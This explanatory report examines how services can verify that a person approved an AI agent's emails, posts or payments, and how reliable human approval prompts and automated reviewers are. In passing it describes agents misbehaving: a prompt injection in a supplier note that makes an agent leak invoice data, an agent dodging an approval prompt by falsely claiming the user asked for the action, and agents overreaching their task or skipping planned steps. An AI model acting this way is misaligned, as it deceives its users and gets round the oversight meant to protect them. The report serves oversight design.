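1. The agent submits a finished draft. The provider stores it and writes it in canonical form, with the sender, every recipient, the subject, the text, and the name and hash of each attachment.
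2. The provider computes a hash *h* of the whole email. It combines *h* with an identifier *id*, a nonce *n* and an expiry time *e* to make a passkey challenge.
3. An app on the customer's phone displays the stored email. It lists all the recipients, including blind copies, and lets the customer open the attachments.
4. The customer approves, and the passkey signs.
5. The provider checks the signature, marks the approval as used and sends the stored email once.
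6. The printing firm receives the proof with the email.

The customer approves on a phone because the agent may control the computer. Attachments need extra care because a file called "receipt.pdf" could contain the customer's tax return, and its hash would show only that the provider sent the file the customer approved.

Blind copies complicate the last step. The customer must see them, but the printing firm must not. The provider can hash the two parts separately, with *v* for everything the firm may see, *b* for the list of blind-copy recipients and *r* for a long random value:

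*h* = H(H(*v*), H(*r*, *b*))

The provider gives the firm H(*r*, *b*) but keeps *r* and *b* secret. The firm computes H(*v*) from the email it received, combines the two hashes to get *h*, rebuilds the challenge from *id*, *n* and *e*, and verifies the signature. The firm learns nothing about who else received the email, or whether anyone did, as long as the provider includes H(*r*, *b*) even when the list is empty.

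The firm also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the customer. The mail provider could sign a statement linking the key to the customer's email address. Many providers already sign outgoing mail with a key for their whole domain, but those signatures show which provider sent an email, and they look the same whether a person approved the email or an agent wrote and sent it on its own.

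For a public post, the platform could publish the proof or display a label such as "approved by the account holder". A label would be much easier to understand, but readers would have to trust the platform. It seems best to do both, so that a journalist or researcher can check an important post.

### Edited, scheduled and repeated posts

The signature on an approved post doesn't cover an edited version. If a platform kept the approval label after an edit, an agent could get approval for a harmless post and then replace the text. The platform should either ask the person to approve the edit or remove the label and keep the approved version available.

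Platforms also change posts themselves, for example by compressing photographs. The simplest solution is to hash the photograph as the person uploaded it, although readers then have to trust the platform's processing. Material outside the post is harder to handle. If an approved email loads a picture from another website, the owner of that site can change the picture later. To prevent this, the mail provider could copy the picture into the email before the customer approves it.

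The canonical form of a scheduled post needs both an approval deadline and a publication time. Otherwise the agent could choose when the post is published. A message sent on schedule can still be false. If the customer approves the confirmation email before the bank has paid, and the bank then rejects the payment, the firm would receive a properly approved email about a payment that never happened. To prevent this, the canonical form could include a condition that the email goes out only after the payment succeeds.

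If the customer wants to announce the leaflets on three platforms, each platform can ask for its own approval, or a scheduling service can collect one approval for all three. For a single approval, the signed data should list each account and the exact text for it, since one platform may need a shorter version. Each platform then checks its own entry. But a passkey works only for the service that registered it, so the platforms would have to accept a signature made on the scheduling service's site and trust that the site showed the customer what was being signed.

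### Pseudonyms and private messages

A shared approval also reveals that the three accounts are linked. Even if the scheduling service hid the other entries from each platform, the platforms could compare the signatures and find them identical. Someone who posts under a pseudonym on one platform would need a separate approval for that platform, signed with a different key.

Whether a single platform can link one person's accounts depends on the identifier it receives. A passkey that a person registers separately for each account has a different public key each time, but systems that verify unique humans usually have to recognise repeat visits. Base explains that in its system, all of one person's claims in the same contract (a program on a blockchain) share an identifier, while their claims in different contracts have unrelated identifiers. A social network that worked this way could discover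 that the account in someone's own name and the account where they discuss an illness belong to the same person. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that World's new version uses single-use identifiers to prevent matching between sites.

Signatures create another problem for private messages, because a recipient who can check a signature can also show it to anybody. This is intended for business email, but it could be dangerous for a joke between friends or a message to a journalist. Some encrypted messaging apps deliberately let recipients verify who sent a message without being able to prove it to others. A proof of approval removes that protection, so platforms shouldn't attach one to private messages by default.

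### People who can't take part

Requiring approval evidence would prevent some people from posting or sending messages. World faces bans or regulatory enforcement in places including Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*. World accepts some identity documents instead of an iris scan, but as of October 2026 this option was open to people from only 17 countries, Breckenridge and colleagues report. Passkeys exclude far fewer people, although someone who uses a library computer and has no smartphone may still struggle to use one.

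If the approval label were optional, a platform wouldn't have to ban unapproved posts, but ranking labelled posts higher could have a similar effect. The platform could reduce the harm by asking for approval only when an agent is posting, but an agent using the person's own browser is hard to detect.

### A prompt for every small act

People make few bank transfers in a day, but an agent that answers customers' questions might write forty replies. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a human "produces rubber-stamp approvals", and recommends pausing only where human judgment changes the outcome. An email provider might ask the person to approve messages with new recipients or attachments, but let the agent answer routine questions under a mandate. The provider should describe those answers as sent with the person's permission,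 since nobody approved the text.

A person could also approve a batch. The platform hashes each of the forty replies, hashes the list of results, and asks for one signature:

*h* = H(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*₄₀)

Each reply still has an exact text that nobody can change afterwards, but the evidence that the person read the fortieth reply is much weaker than if it had been the only one.

Even a separate approval prompt for each post doesn't limit how much machine-written text one person can publish. At five seconds each, someone could approve a thousand posts in less than an hour and a half. To prevent this, a platform needs a limit per person, and it has to know which accounts belong to the same person to enforce that limit across them.

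## How often do people approve what they should refuse?

In three experiments from 2026, people supervising AI agents approved between 24% and 86% of the requests they should have refused. The experiments used different prompts and tasks, so neither figure can be used to predict how often a bank's customers would make the same mistake. But even 24% is high enough to concern a bank that has a customer's valid signature for a payment of 4,800 euros and needs to know whether the customer intended to pay only 480.

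Approval fatigue is part of the explanation. If the customer did approve the 4,800 euros by mistake, they may have approved thirty harmless payments that month and stopped taking in the text. Psychologists call this habituation, which *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) defines as a decreased response to repeated stimulation. But the prompt might also have been too vague for careful reading to help, such as "Allow the agent to continue?" The customer might have been in a hurry because the printing firm wanted its money by noon. Or the agent might have been right so often that checking it again seemed a waste of time.

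A bank can rewrite a vague prompt, but it can't remove a customer's deadline, and trusting a reliable agent isn't always a mistake. The signature looks the same in every case, so the bank can't tell afterwards whether the customer misunderstood the prompt, was rushed, or trusted the agent.

### Consent dialogs, browser warnings and login prompts

People clicked through dialogs before they had AI agents. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more users accepted it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that users had learned to accept anything resembling a licence agreement because they have to accept those agreements to continue. If so, a customer could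 approve even a bank's first request out of a habit learned elsewhere.

Habituation can start quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically after the second exposure and fell further after that. This doesn't prove that people made worse decisions, since a familiar image may take less effort to recognise. But in a three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues, users became substantially less likely to heed warnings.

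Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland*, the largest of these older studies, is more encouraging. It recorded how users responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in May and June 2013. Users ignored between 9% and 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They ignored 33% of warnings about a site's security certificate in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The two browsers worded the certificate warnings differently and required different numbers of clicks. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, while Firefox normally remembered the user's decision. The study found that people who saw warnings more often paid less attention to them.

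They also point out that clicking through can be an informed choice, because many certificate warnings are false alarms. A fifth of the Firefox users who clicked through a certificate warning changed a default setting first, so they were presumably thinking about their choice.

Attackers can deliberately repeat approval requests until someone accepts one. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker who had probably bought a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which blocked access at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts and gained greater access to tools including Slack. Fatigue is the most likely reason the contractor accepted, but Uber doesn't explain why.

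The attacker needed just one mistake. If someone wrongly approves a request with probability *p*, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *n* independent requests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Someone who wrongly approves 5% of the requests they should refuse has a 64% chance of approving at least one out of twenty. Fatigue would increase that chance by raising the error rate as the requests continue. A compromised agent can also benefit from repeated requests if the bank doesn't limit how many it can send.

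### What a 97% approval rate means

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products ask people to approve actions while the agent is working, and that one coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests.

The best-known figure on how people respond to permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's newer figure, from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%.

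Neither figure shows that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of all requests. The approval rate depends both on how often the agent asks for something reasonable and on how often people notice when it doesn't, so the rate alone doesn't measure how attentive they are.

Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of its permission requests. This is weak evidence, because people can reject a safe plan when they would rather do the work another way. The 3% rejection rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips prompts.

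To measure carelessness, researchers need requests that people clearly ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

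Habituation could explain that decline, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't risking their own projects. But even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

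*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with a lower rate. When asked about each action separately, participants approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task, or 40.3%.

### Why people stop checking

Incident reports give some idea of how approval fails outside experiments. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest possible attacks or weaknesses. They counted user review as a cause in 105 reports.

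In 80 of the 105 cases, software had approved the action automatically without showing the user a prompt, for example because the user had chosen a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. Zhong and colleagues say that users take this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Fatigue can therefore result in no human approval at all, as well as in careless approvals.

The researchers blamed uninformative prompts in 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80. One prompt, from OpenAI's Codex, showed a long line of shell code for approval when the user had only wanted to change a word in a file. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains.

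These counts don't show how often review fails. People rarely file a public report after refusing a dangerous action, and they can't report harm they never notice.

Software practitioners describe similar problems. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The answers below overlap because people could choose more than one:

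| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People probably overstate how careful they are. In another part of the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read requests carefully.

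The interviews illustrate the separate causes. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another approves without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third complained that the agent no longer saves any time when it prompts "every 10 seconds". Several paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable.

How carefully people check also depends on the request. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete something or gain more privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible when time is short, but it helps only if the prompt makes a dangerous request look dangerous, and a payment of 4,800 euros to a familiar printing firm may not look dangerous even when it is.

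Trust causes a different problem, because people who rely on an agent can feel sure they have checked its work enough when they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions explained that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code. Participants still left the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

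They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The time they took was therefore a better guide to whether they had caught the defect than how sure they felt, although fixing a defect also takes time. These people were accepting finished work rather than approving an action in advance, but the result suggests that a bank would learn little by adding an "Are you sure?" button.

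*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the reviewers' increased trust was justified.

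Yu and colleagues think habituation is the better explanation because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly. They do have some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. It still seems impossible to tell from these data how much of the change was carelessness.

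### An experiment with four prompts

To judge how strong an approval is as evidence, a service needs to know both how often people approve legitimate requests and how often they approve unsafe ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* measured both rates in an experiment in which 80 people made a total of 960 decisions.

Each participant reviewed requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

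The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four prompt designs:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact values the agent would use, such as the file and recipient.
- The log prompt also quoted the user's original restrictions and listed everything the agent had done, in order.
- The consequence prompt contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result. For example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It didn't say whether this broke the user's rules.

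Everyone judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, so each design received 120 decisions of each kind.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

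People approved fewer unsafe requests as the prompts gave them more information. They also refused slightly more of the legitimate ones and took longer. At these speeds, approving an agent's forty email replies would take about 11 minutes with the plain prompt and 22 with the consequence prompt.

It is unclear whether organising the facts helped beyond providing them. After adjusting for factors such as task type and request order, the researchers estimated that the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the consequence prompt could be much better or slightly worse than the log. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

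Even with the consequence prompt, people approved 7 of 40 requests that were visibly wrong on their own, such as a request to send something to a prohibited recipient. They approved 22 of 80 requests that were wrong only because of what had happened earlier.

### How much an approval changes the odds

These results make it possible to estimate how strongly an approval suggests that a request was legitimate. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often people approve legitimate requests with how often they approve unsafe ones:

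*LR* = P(approval | legitimate) / P(approval | unsafe)

Each prompt received 120 requests of each kind, so the 120s cancel out:

- Plain prompt: *LR* = 110/66 ≈ 1.7
- Consequence prompt: *LR* = 103/29 ≈ 3.6

With the plain prompt, people were therefore 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as an unsafe one, and with the consequence prompt they were 3.6 times as likely. If people approved everything, the ratio would be 1, and an approval would give the bank no information about whether the request was legitimate.

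Suppose the bank already expects 90% of agents' requests to be legitimate. The odds are then 9 to 1, and an approval multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

- Plain prompt: 9 × 110/66 = 15, or 15 to 1, which is about 94%
- Consequence prompt: 9 × 103/29 ≈ 32, or 32 to 1, which is about 97%

The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Legitimate before approval | After approval with the plain prompt | After approval with the consequence prompt |
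|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| 90% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

If a bank's other checks already block most bad requests, nearly everything its customers approve will be legitimate, mainly because of those checks rather than the approvals. In a dispute over a payment that already looks suspicious, the payment is much less likely to be legitimate before the approval is considered, and an approval with the plain prompt is weak evidence that it was legitimate.

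Raising the share of approved requests that are safe from 94% to 97% halves the share that are unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, customers would approve 55 of them with the plain prompt and about 24 with the consequence prompt. With the consequence prompt, they would also refuse about 128 legitimate requests instead of 75, which impatient customers might find hard to accept.

A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval. With either prompt, people were about 5.4 times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a legitimate one. But if 90% of all requests were legitimate, about five in eight refused requests would be legitimate. A bank should therefore respect a refusal without treating it as proof that the agent misbehaved.

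All of these numbers are rough. If each decision were independent, sampling error alone would put the 3.6 between about 2.6 and 4.9, but the real range is wider because each person made twelve decisions. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and they judged invented tasks in which they had nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment by Schechter and others in which 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Customers might likewise take more care with their own money than the volunteers took with someone else's files.

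However, half the requests in the 80-person experiment were unsafe, which probably made people more alert than usual, and twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones and approved it 86.4% of the time. If they approved ordinary requests at the 97% rate of Claude Code's users, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1, and an approval would raise the bank's 90% to 91%. This estimate combines figures from two different groups, and most people find a coding command harder to judge than the price of some leaflets. But a bank whose customers approve dozens of routine requests a day should probably expect a ratio closer to 1.1 than to 3.6.

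## What makes careless approval rarer?

The simplest remedy for careless approval is to ask people less often. A bank could ask only about payments that are large or hard to reverse, and let the agent make the rest under a mandate. Customers should then have more attention for each prompt, but the bank will have no approval for the payments it didn't ask about.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with an approver who became more likely to approve with each prompt in a ten-task session:

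| What the service asks about | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Everything | 35% |
| Only amounts and new payees | 31% |
| Nothing | 62% |

With selective prompts, actions that the service allowed without asking accounted for 25 of the 31 percentage points, and mistaken approvals for only about 6. An approval was much better evidence than when the service asked about everything, but four out of five successful attacks left no approval to examine. The researchers assumed the rate at which people tire, and assuming a different rate changed the ranking, so the percentages illustrate the trade-off rather than predict what customers would do.

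Which actions trigger a prompt matters as much as how many prompts there are. The simulated approver's gateway can require approval for new recipients, amounts over a threshold and destructive actions such as deletion. A service shouldn't rely on the agent to report when approval is needed, because in one of the simulated attacks the agent avoided a prompt by claiming that the user had requested the action.

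Past approvals are also a poor guide to what a user wants, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn. A bank that stopped asking about a payee after ten approvals could treat ten careless clicks as permission for an eleventh payment. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize "always allow" buttons for widening an agent's permissions without a systematic way to narrow them again. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command, and another 5% had allowed every command outright.

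### Rules written in advance

Customers could also choose which actions need a prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

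The study compared three designs:

- **Approval of each action:** 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** A language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the 44 people in this group. The ten included all seven that went beyond the task.
- **Rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

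| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 97 of 245 (39.6%) |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Rules took 13 seconds less than approving each action. That difference could easily be due to chance, although it might grow with longer use because people write the rules only once. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

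The rules protected people less mainly because they seldom settled anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. The 245 overreaching actions in this group then went as follows:

- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 through.
- "Ask" rules produced 199 prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

People had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know what the agent would request. In 56 cases, people had answered "never" to a similar example before the simulated day began, but they approved 24 of those actions when prompted.

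Approving an action wasn't necessarily careless. The study counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 allowed that call. Some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Participants also had none of their own money or messages at stake.

### Why the approval rate under rules is misleading

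When prompted, people who had written rules approved 66.8% of overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% for people who decided on each action individually. The two percentages cover different selections of people and actions, so the difference doesn't by itself show that writing rules makes people careless.

For example, all 34 people who were asked to approve each action saw the agent's request to read private messages, and 12 (35%) approved it. In the rules group, only 23 of 35 people saw the request, and 17 (74%) approved it. The other 12 got no prompt because ten had chosen "never" and two had chosen "allow". The ten who chose "never" would probably have refused in most cases, so leaving them out raises the approval rate even if writing rules changed nobody's mind. If all ten had seen the prompt and refused, and the other two had approved, the rate would have been 19 of 35, or 54%. Selection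 could therefore explain about half of the gap between the groups for this action.

The 20.1-point difference in blocking avoids this problem because it counts every overreaching action, including those the rules settled. But it compares complete designs that differed in several ways, such as when people made decisions and how many prompts they saw. Also, 19 of the 35 people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but they don't explain the difference, which was 25.0 points without them.

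The rules in this study therefore probably protected people less than asking about each action, but the study can't show why people approved more at the prompt. Narrower rules might work better, because "allow up to 500 euros to this printing firm" leaves the user less to decide later than "ask before spending money". The study suggests that software could propose such rules after repeated decisions and ask the user to confirm them, though a tired user might confirm a bad rule as readily as a bad payment.

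Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a bank couldn't use a satisfaction survey to find out which design protected its customers best.

### Approving a plan

Another way to reduce prompts is to ask for one approval of a whole plan, such as "check the invoice, pay the firm and email a confirmation". People may examine a plan more closely than a single command, but the plan has to be good and the agent has to follow it.

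*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, step in while the agent carried it out, do both or do neither. Many people trusted flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. Editing did help with one badly flawed plan, which combined two actions in a single step and caused the agent to miss a transaction. Nobody got a correct result from the original plan, but 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

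Editing also damaged good plans. In three tasks, plans that started with a score of five out of five averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. People who could edit plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

In one travel task, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, even though the plan was perfect. Only 3% to 6% of people who couldn't step in during the work got a correct result, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could. Similarly, a customer who approves "pay the firm" hasn't approved a payment of 4,800 euros.

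The agent may also depart from the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models. The software's built-in instructions told the agent to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. Some models kept closely to this order, while others skipped steps. In one run, the agent submitted a fix without reproducing the bug or testing the fix. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced the violations. No user had approved these plans, but an agent can ignore an approved plan just as easily if nothing outside the agent enforces it. A bank can enforce the payee and amount in a plan, but it can't tell whether the agent checked the invoice.

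A compromise is to approve the work at a few points along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that chooses those points by weighing the time people spend checking against the time they would lose redoing work after finding a mistake late. In an experiment with 48 people, participants finished 13.5% faster with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 preferred them. This approach suits work that people can redo. But a bank can't simply reverse a payment to a thief, so it should always ask for approval just before the money leaves, even if a model that minimises time would put the check elsewhere.

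### Number matching

Repeated approval requests were a problem for login systems before they were one for AI agents. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that, in Microsoft's studies, about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. An attacker who has stolen the passwords of 100 users therefore has about a 63% chance that at least one of them accepts.

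Number matching prevents a user from approving a login with just a careless tap. The login screen displays a two-digit number, and the user has to type it into an app on their phone. If an attacker is logging in from somewhere else, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't know it. The attacker would have to contact the user and persuade them to type it.

Weinert also reported that number matching, combined with showing the login's location and the app involved, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks" in live customer environments. This is encouraging, but Weinert was describing Microsoft's own product, gave no counts, and didn't separate the effect of the number from that of the added details. *Implementing Number Matching*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends the method as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet use phishing-resistant logins such as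 passkeys. The inconvenience to users is small. Number matching doesn't work on smartwatches, so people have to take out their phones, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft enables number matching for all Authenticator push notifications*.

Number matching would help less against an agent on the customer's own computer. The number would appear on the screen in front of the customer, who is expecting a request, and it wouldn't reveal that the agent had entered 4,800 euros instead of 480. A bank could instead ask the customer to type the amount from the invoice into their phone, and refuse the payment if that amount didn't match the order. This would make the customer think about the amount, unless they copied it from the prompt. It would be worth testing whether this reduces mistakes with agents' payments.

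### Limits on repeated requests

A compromised agent can keep asking for approval until the customer gives in. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven agent runtimes they could test limited the number of approval requests. In five of them, an agent could raise 20 requests at once.

The researchers' own gateway merges identical requests, shows one prompt at a time per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In their simulation, attacks by repeated requests succeeded every time without these limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them. The researchers chose the rates at which the simulated approver overlooked suspicious details, so these figures don't estimate how often real people would give in.

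The benefit of a lockout depends on how often a person makes mistakes. For someone who wrongly approves 5% of the requests they should refuse, a lockout after three refusals cuts the attacker's chance of success from 64% over twenty requests to about 14%. For someone who wrongly approves 20%, the chance is still 49%. Lockouts are useful, but they can't make up for a prompt that people often misread. They can also inconvenience honest users, since an agent that makes three innocent mistakes would lock itself out.

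A refusal can also be a warning sign. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023) repeats CISA's advice to investigate refused login requests, because they may mean that someone has stolen the password. If a customer refuses a payment, the bank could similarly suspend the agent's access until the customer confirms that nothing is wrong.

### Delays and second approvers

A bank could delay the largest payments. If it held the 4,800 euros until the next morning and sent a reminder, the customer could check the payment again without the pressure of the printing firm's noon deadline. But a customer with a genuinely urgent payment would have to wait too.

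*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* proposes, but does not test, another kind of delay for actions that people can undo. The agent announces the action and carries it out after a short countdown unless the user cancels. This saves the user a click, but it no longer records an approval, because a user who didn't cancel may have been away from the screen.

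A second approver could catch what the first one missed. In the 80-person study of prompt designs, people with the best prompt approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of legitimate ones. If two such people decided independently and both had to approve, about 6% of unsafe requests and 74% of legitimate ones would go through. Approval would then be about 12.6 times as likely for a legitimate request as for an unsafe one, up from 3.6 times with one approver, but more than a quarter of legitimate requests would be refused.

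Two approvers are unlikely to be independent if they rely on the same display, as Bybit's signers did, and each may assume that the other has checked. The second approver would probably add more by looking at different evidence. For example, an accountant could catch a forged invoice that looked perfect on the approval screen by comparing its account number with the printing firm's earlier invoices. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would help with agents' requests, and many private customers have nobody who could act as a second approver.

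### Automated reviewers

A program can also review the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues reported that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 agent products they studied relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic made auto mode, an automated reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic described how it works in an earlier article. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. A language model reviews the others. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow a bad command. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one decides whether to block it. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking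 the user.

The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed.

Those commands were clearly dangerous. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

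Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they cover coding rather than payments. Still, for routine commands the reviewer is probably safer than a person who approves nearly everything. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

An automated reviewer may not prevent careless approval if it only refers problems to a person. In the 113-person study, the reviewer referred all 308 overreaching actions to people, who approved 142 of them. Auto mode is instead designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

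However well it performs, an automated reviewer's decision is not a human approval. It gives the bank no evidence that anyone was at the device, saw the payment or wanted it. Microsoft's design for agent approvals, which Kodathala and colleagues tested, doesn't accept a language model's output where it requires a human decision. A bank that combines several of these remedies should therefore label each payment according to how it was permitted:

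| How the payment went ahead | What the bank can accurately record |
|---|---|
| The customer approved it at a prompt | The customer's key approved this payment |
| It met a rule or mandate that the customer had signed | The customer's key approved the limits, and the payment was within them |
| A countdown ended | Nobody cancelled the payment in the time allowed |
| An automated reviewer allowed it | This version of the reviewer allowed the payment under these settings |

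If the bank labelled all four payments "approved by customer", nobody reading the records later could tell which ones a person had seen before the money left.

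## How much does an approval record count for in a dispute?

When a bank customer denies approving a transaction, a valid signature helps the bank but seldom settles the dispute. In the European Union, a record that someone used the customer's card or phone isn't automatically enough to prove that the customer agreed. In the United States, the bank also has to prove its case, but a customer who gave an agent their banking password may have few grounds to dispute what the agent did.

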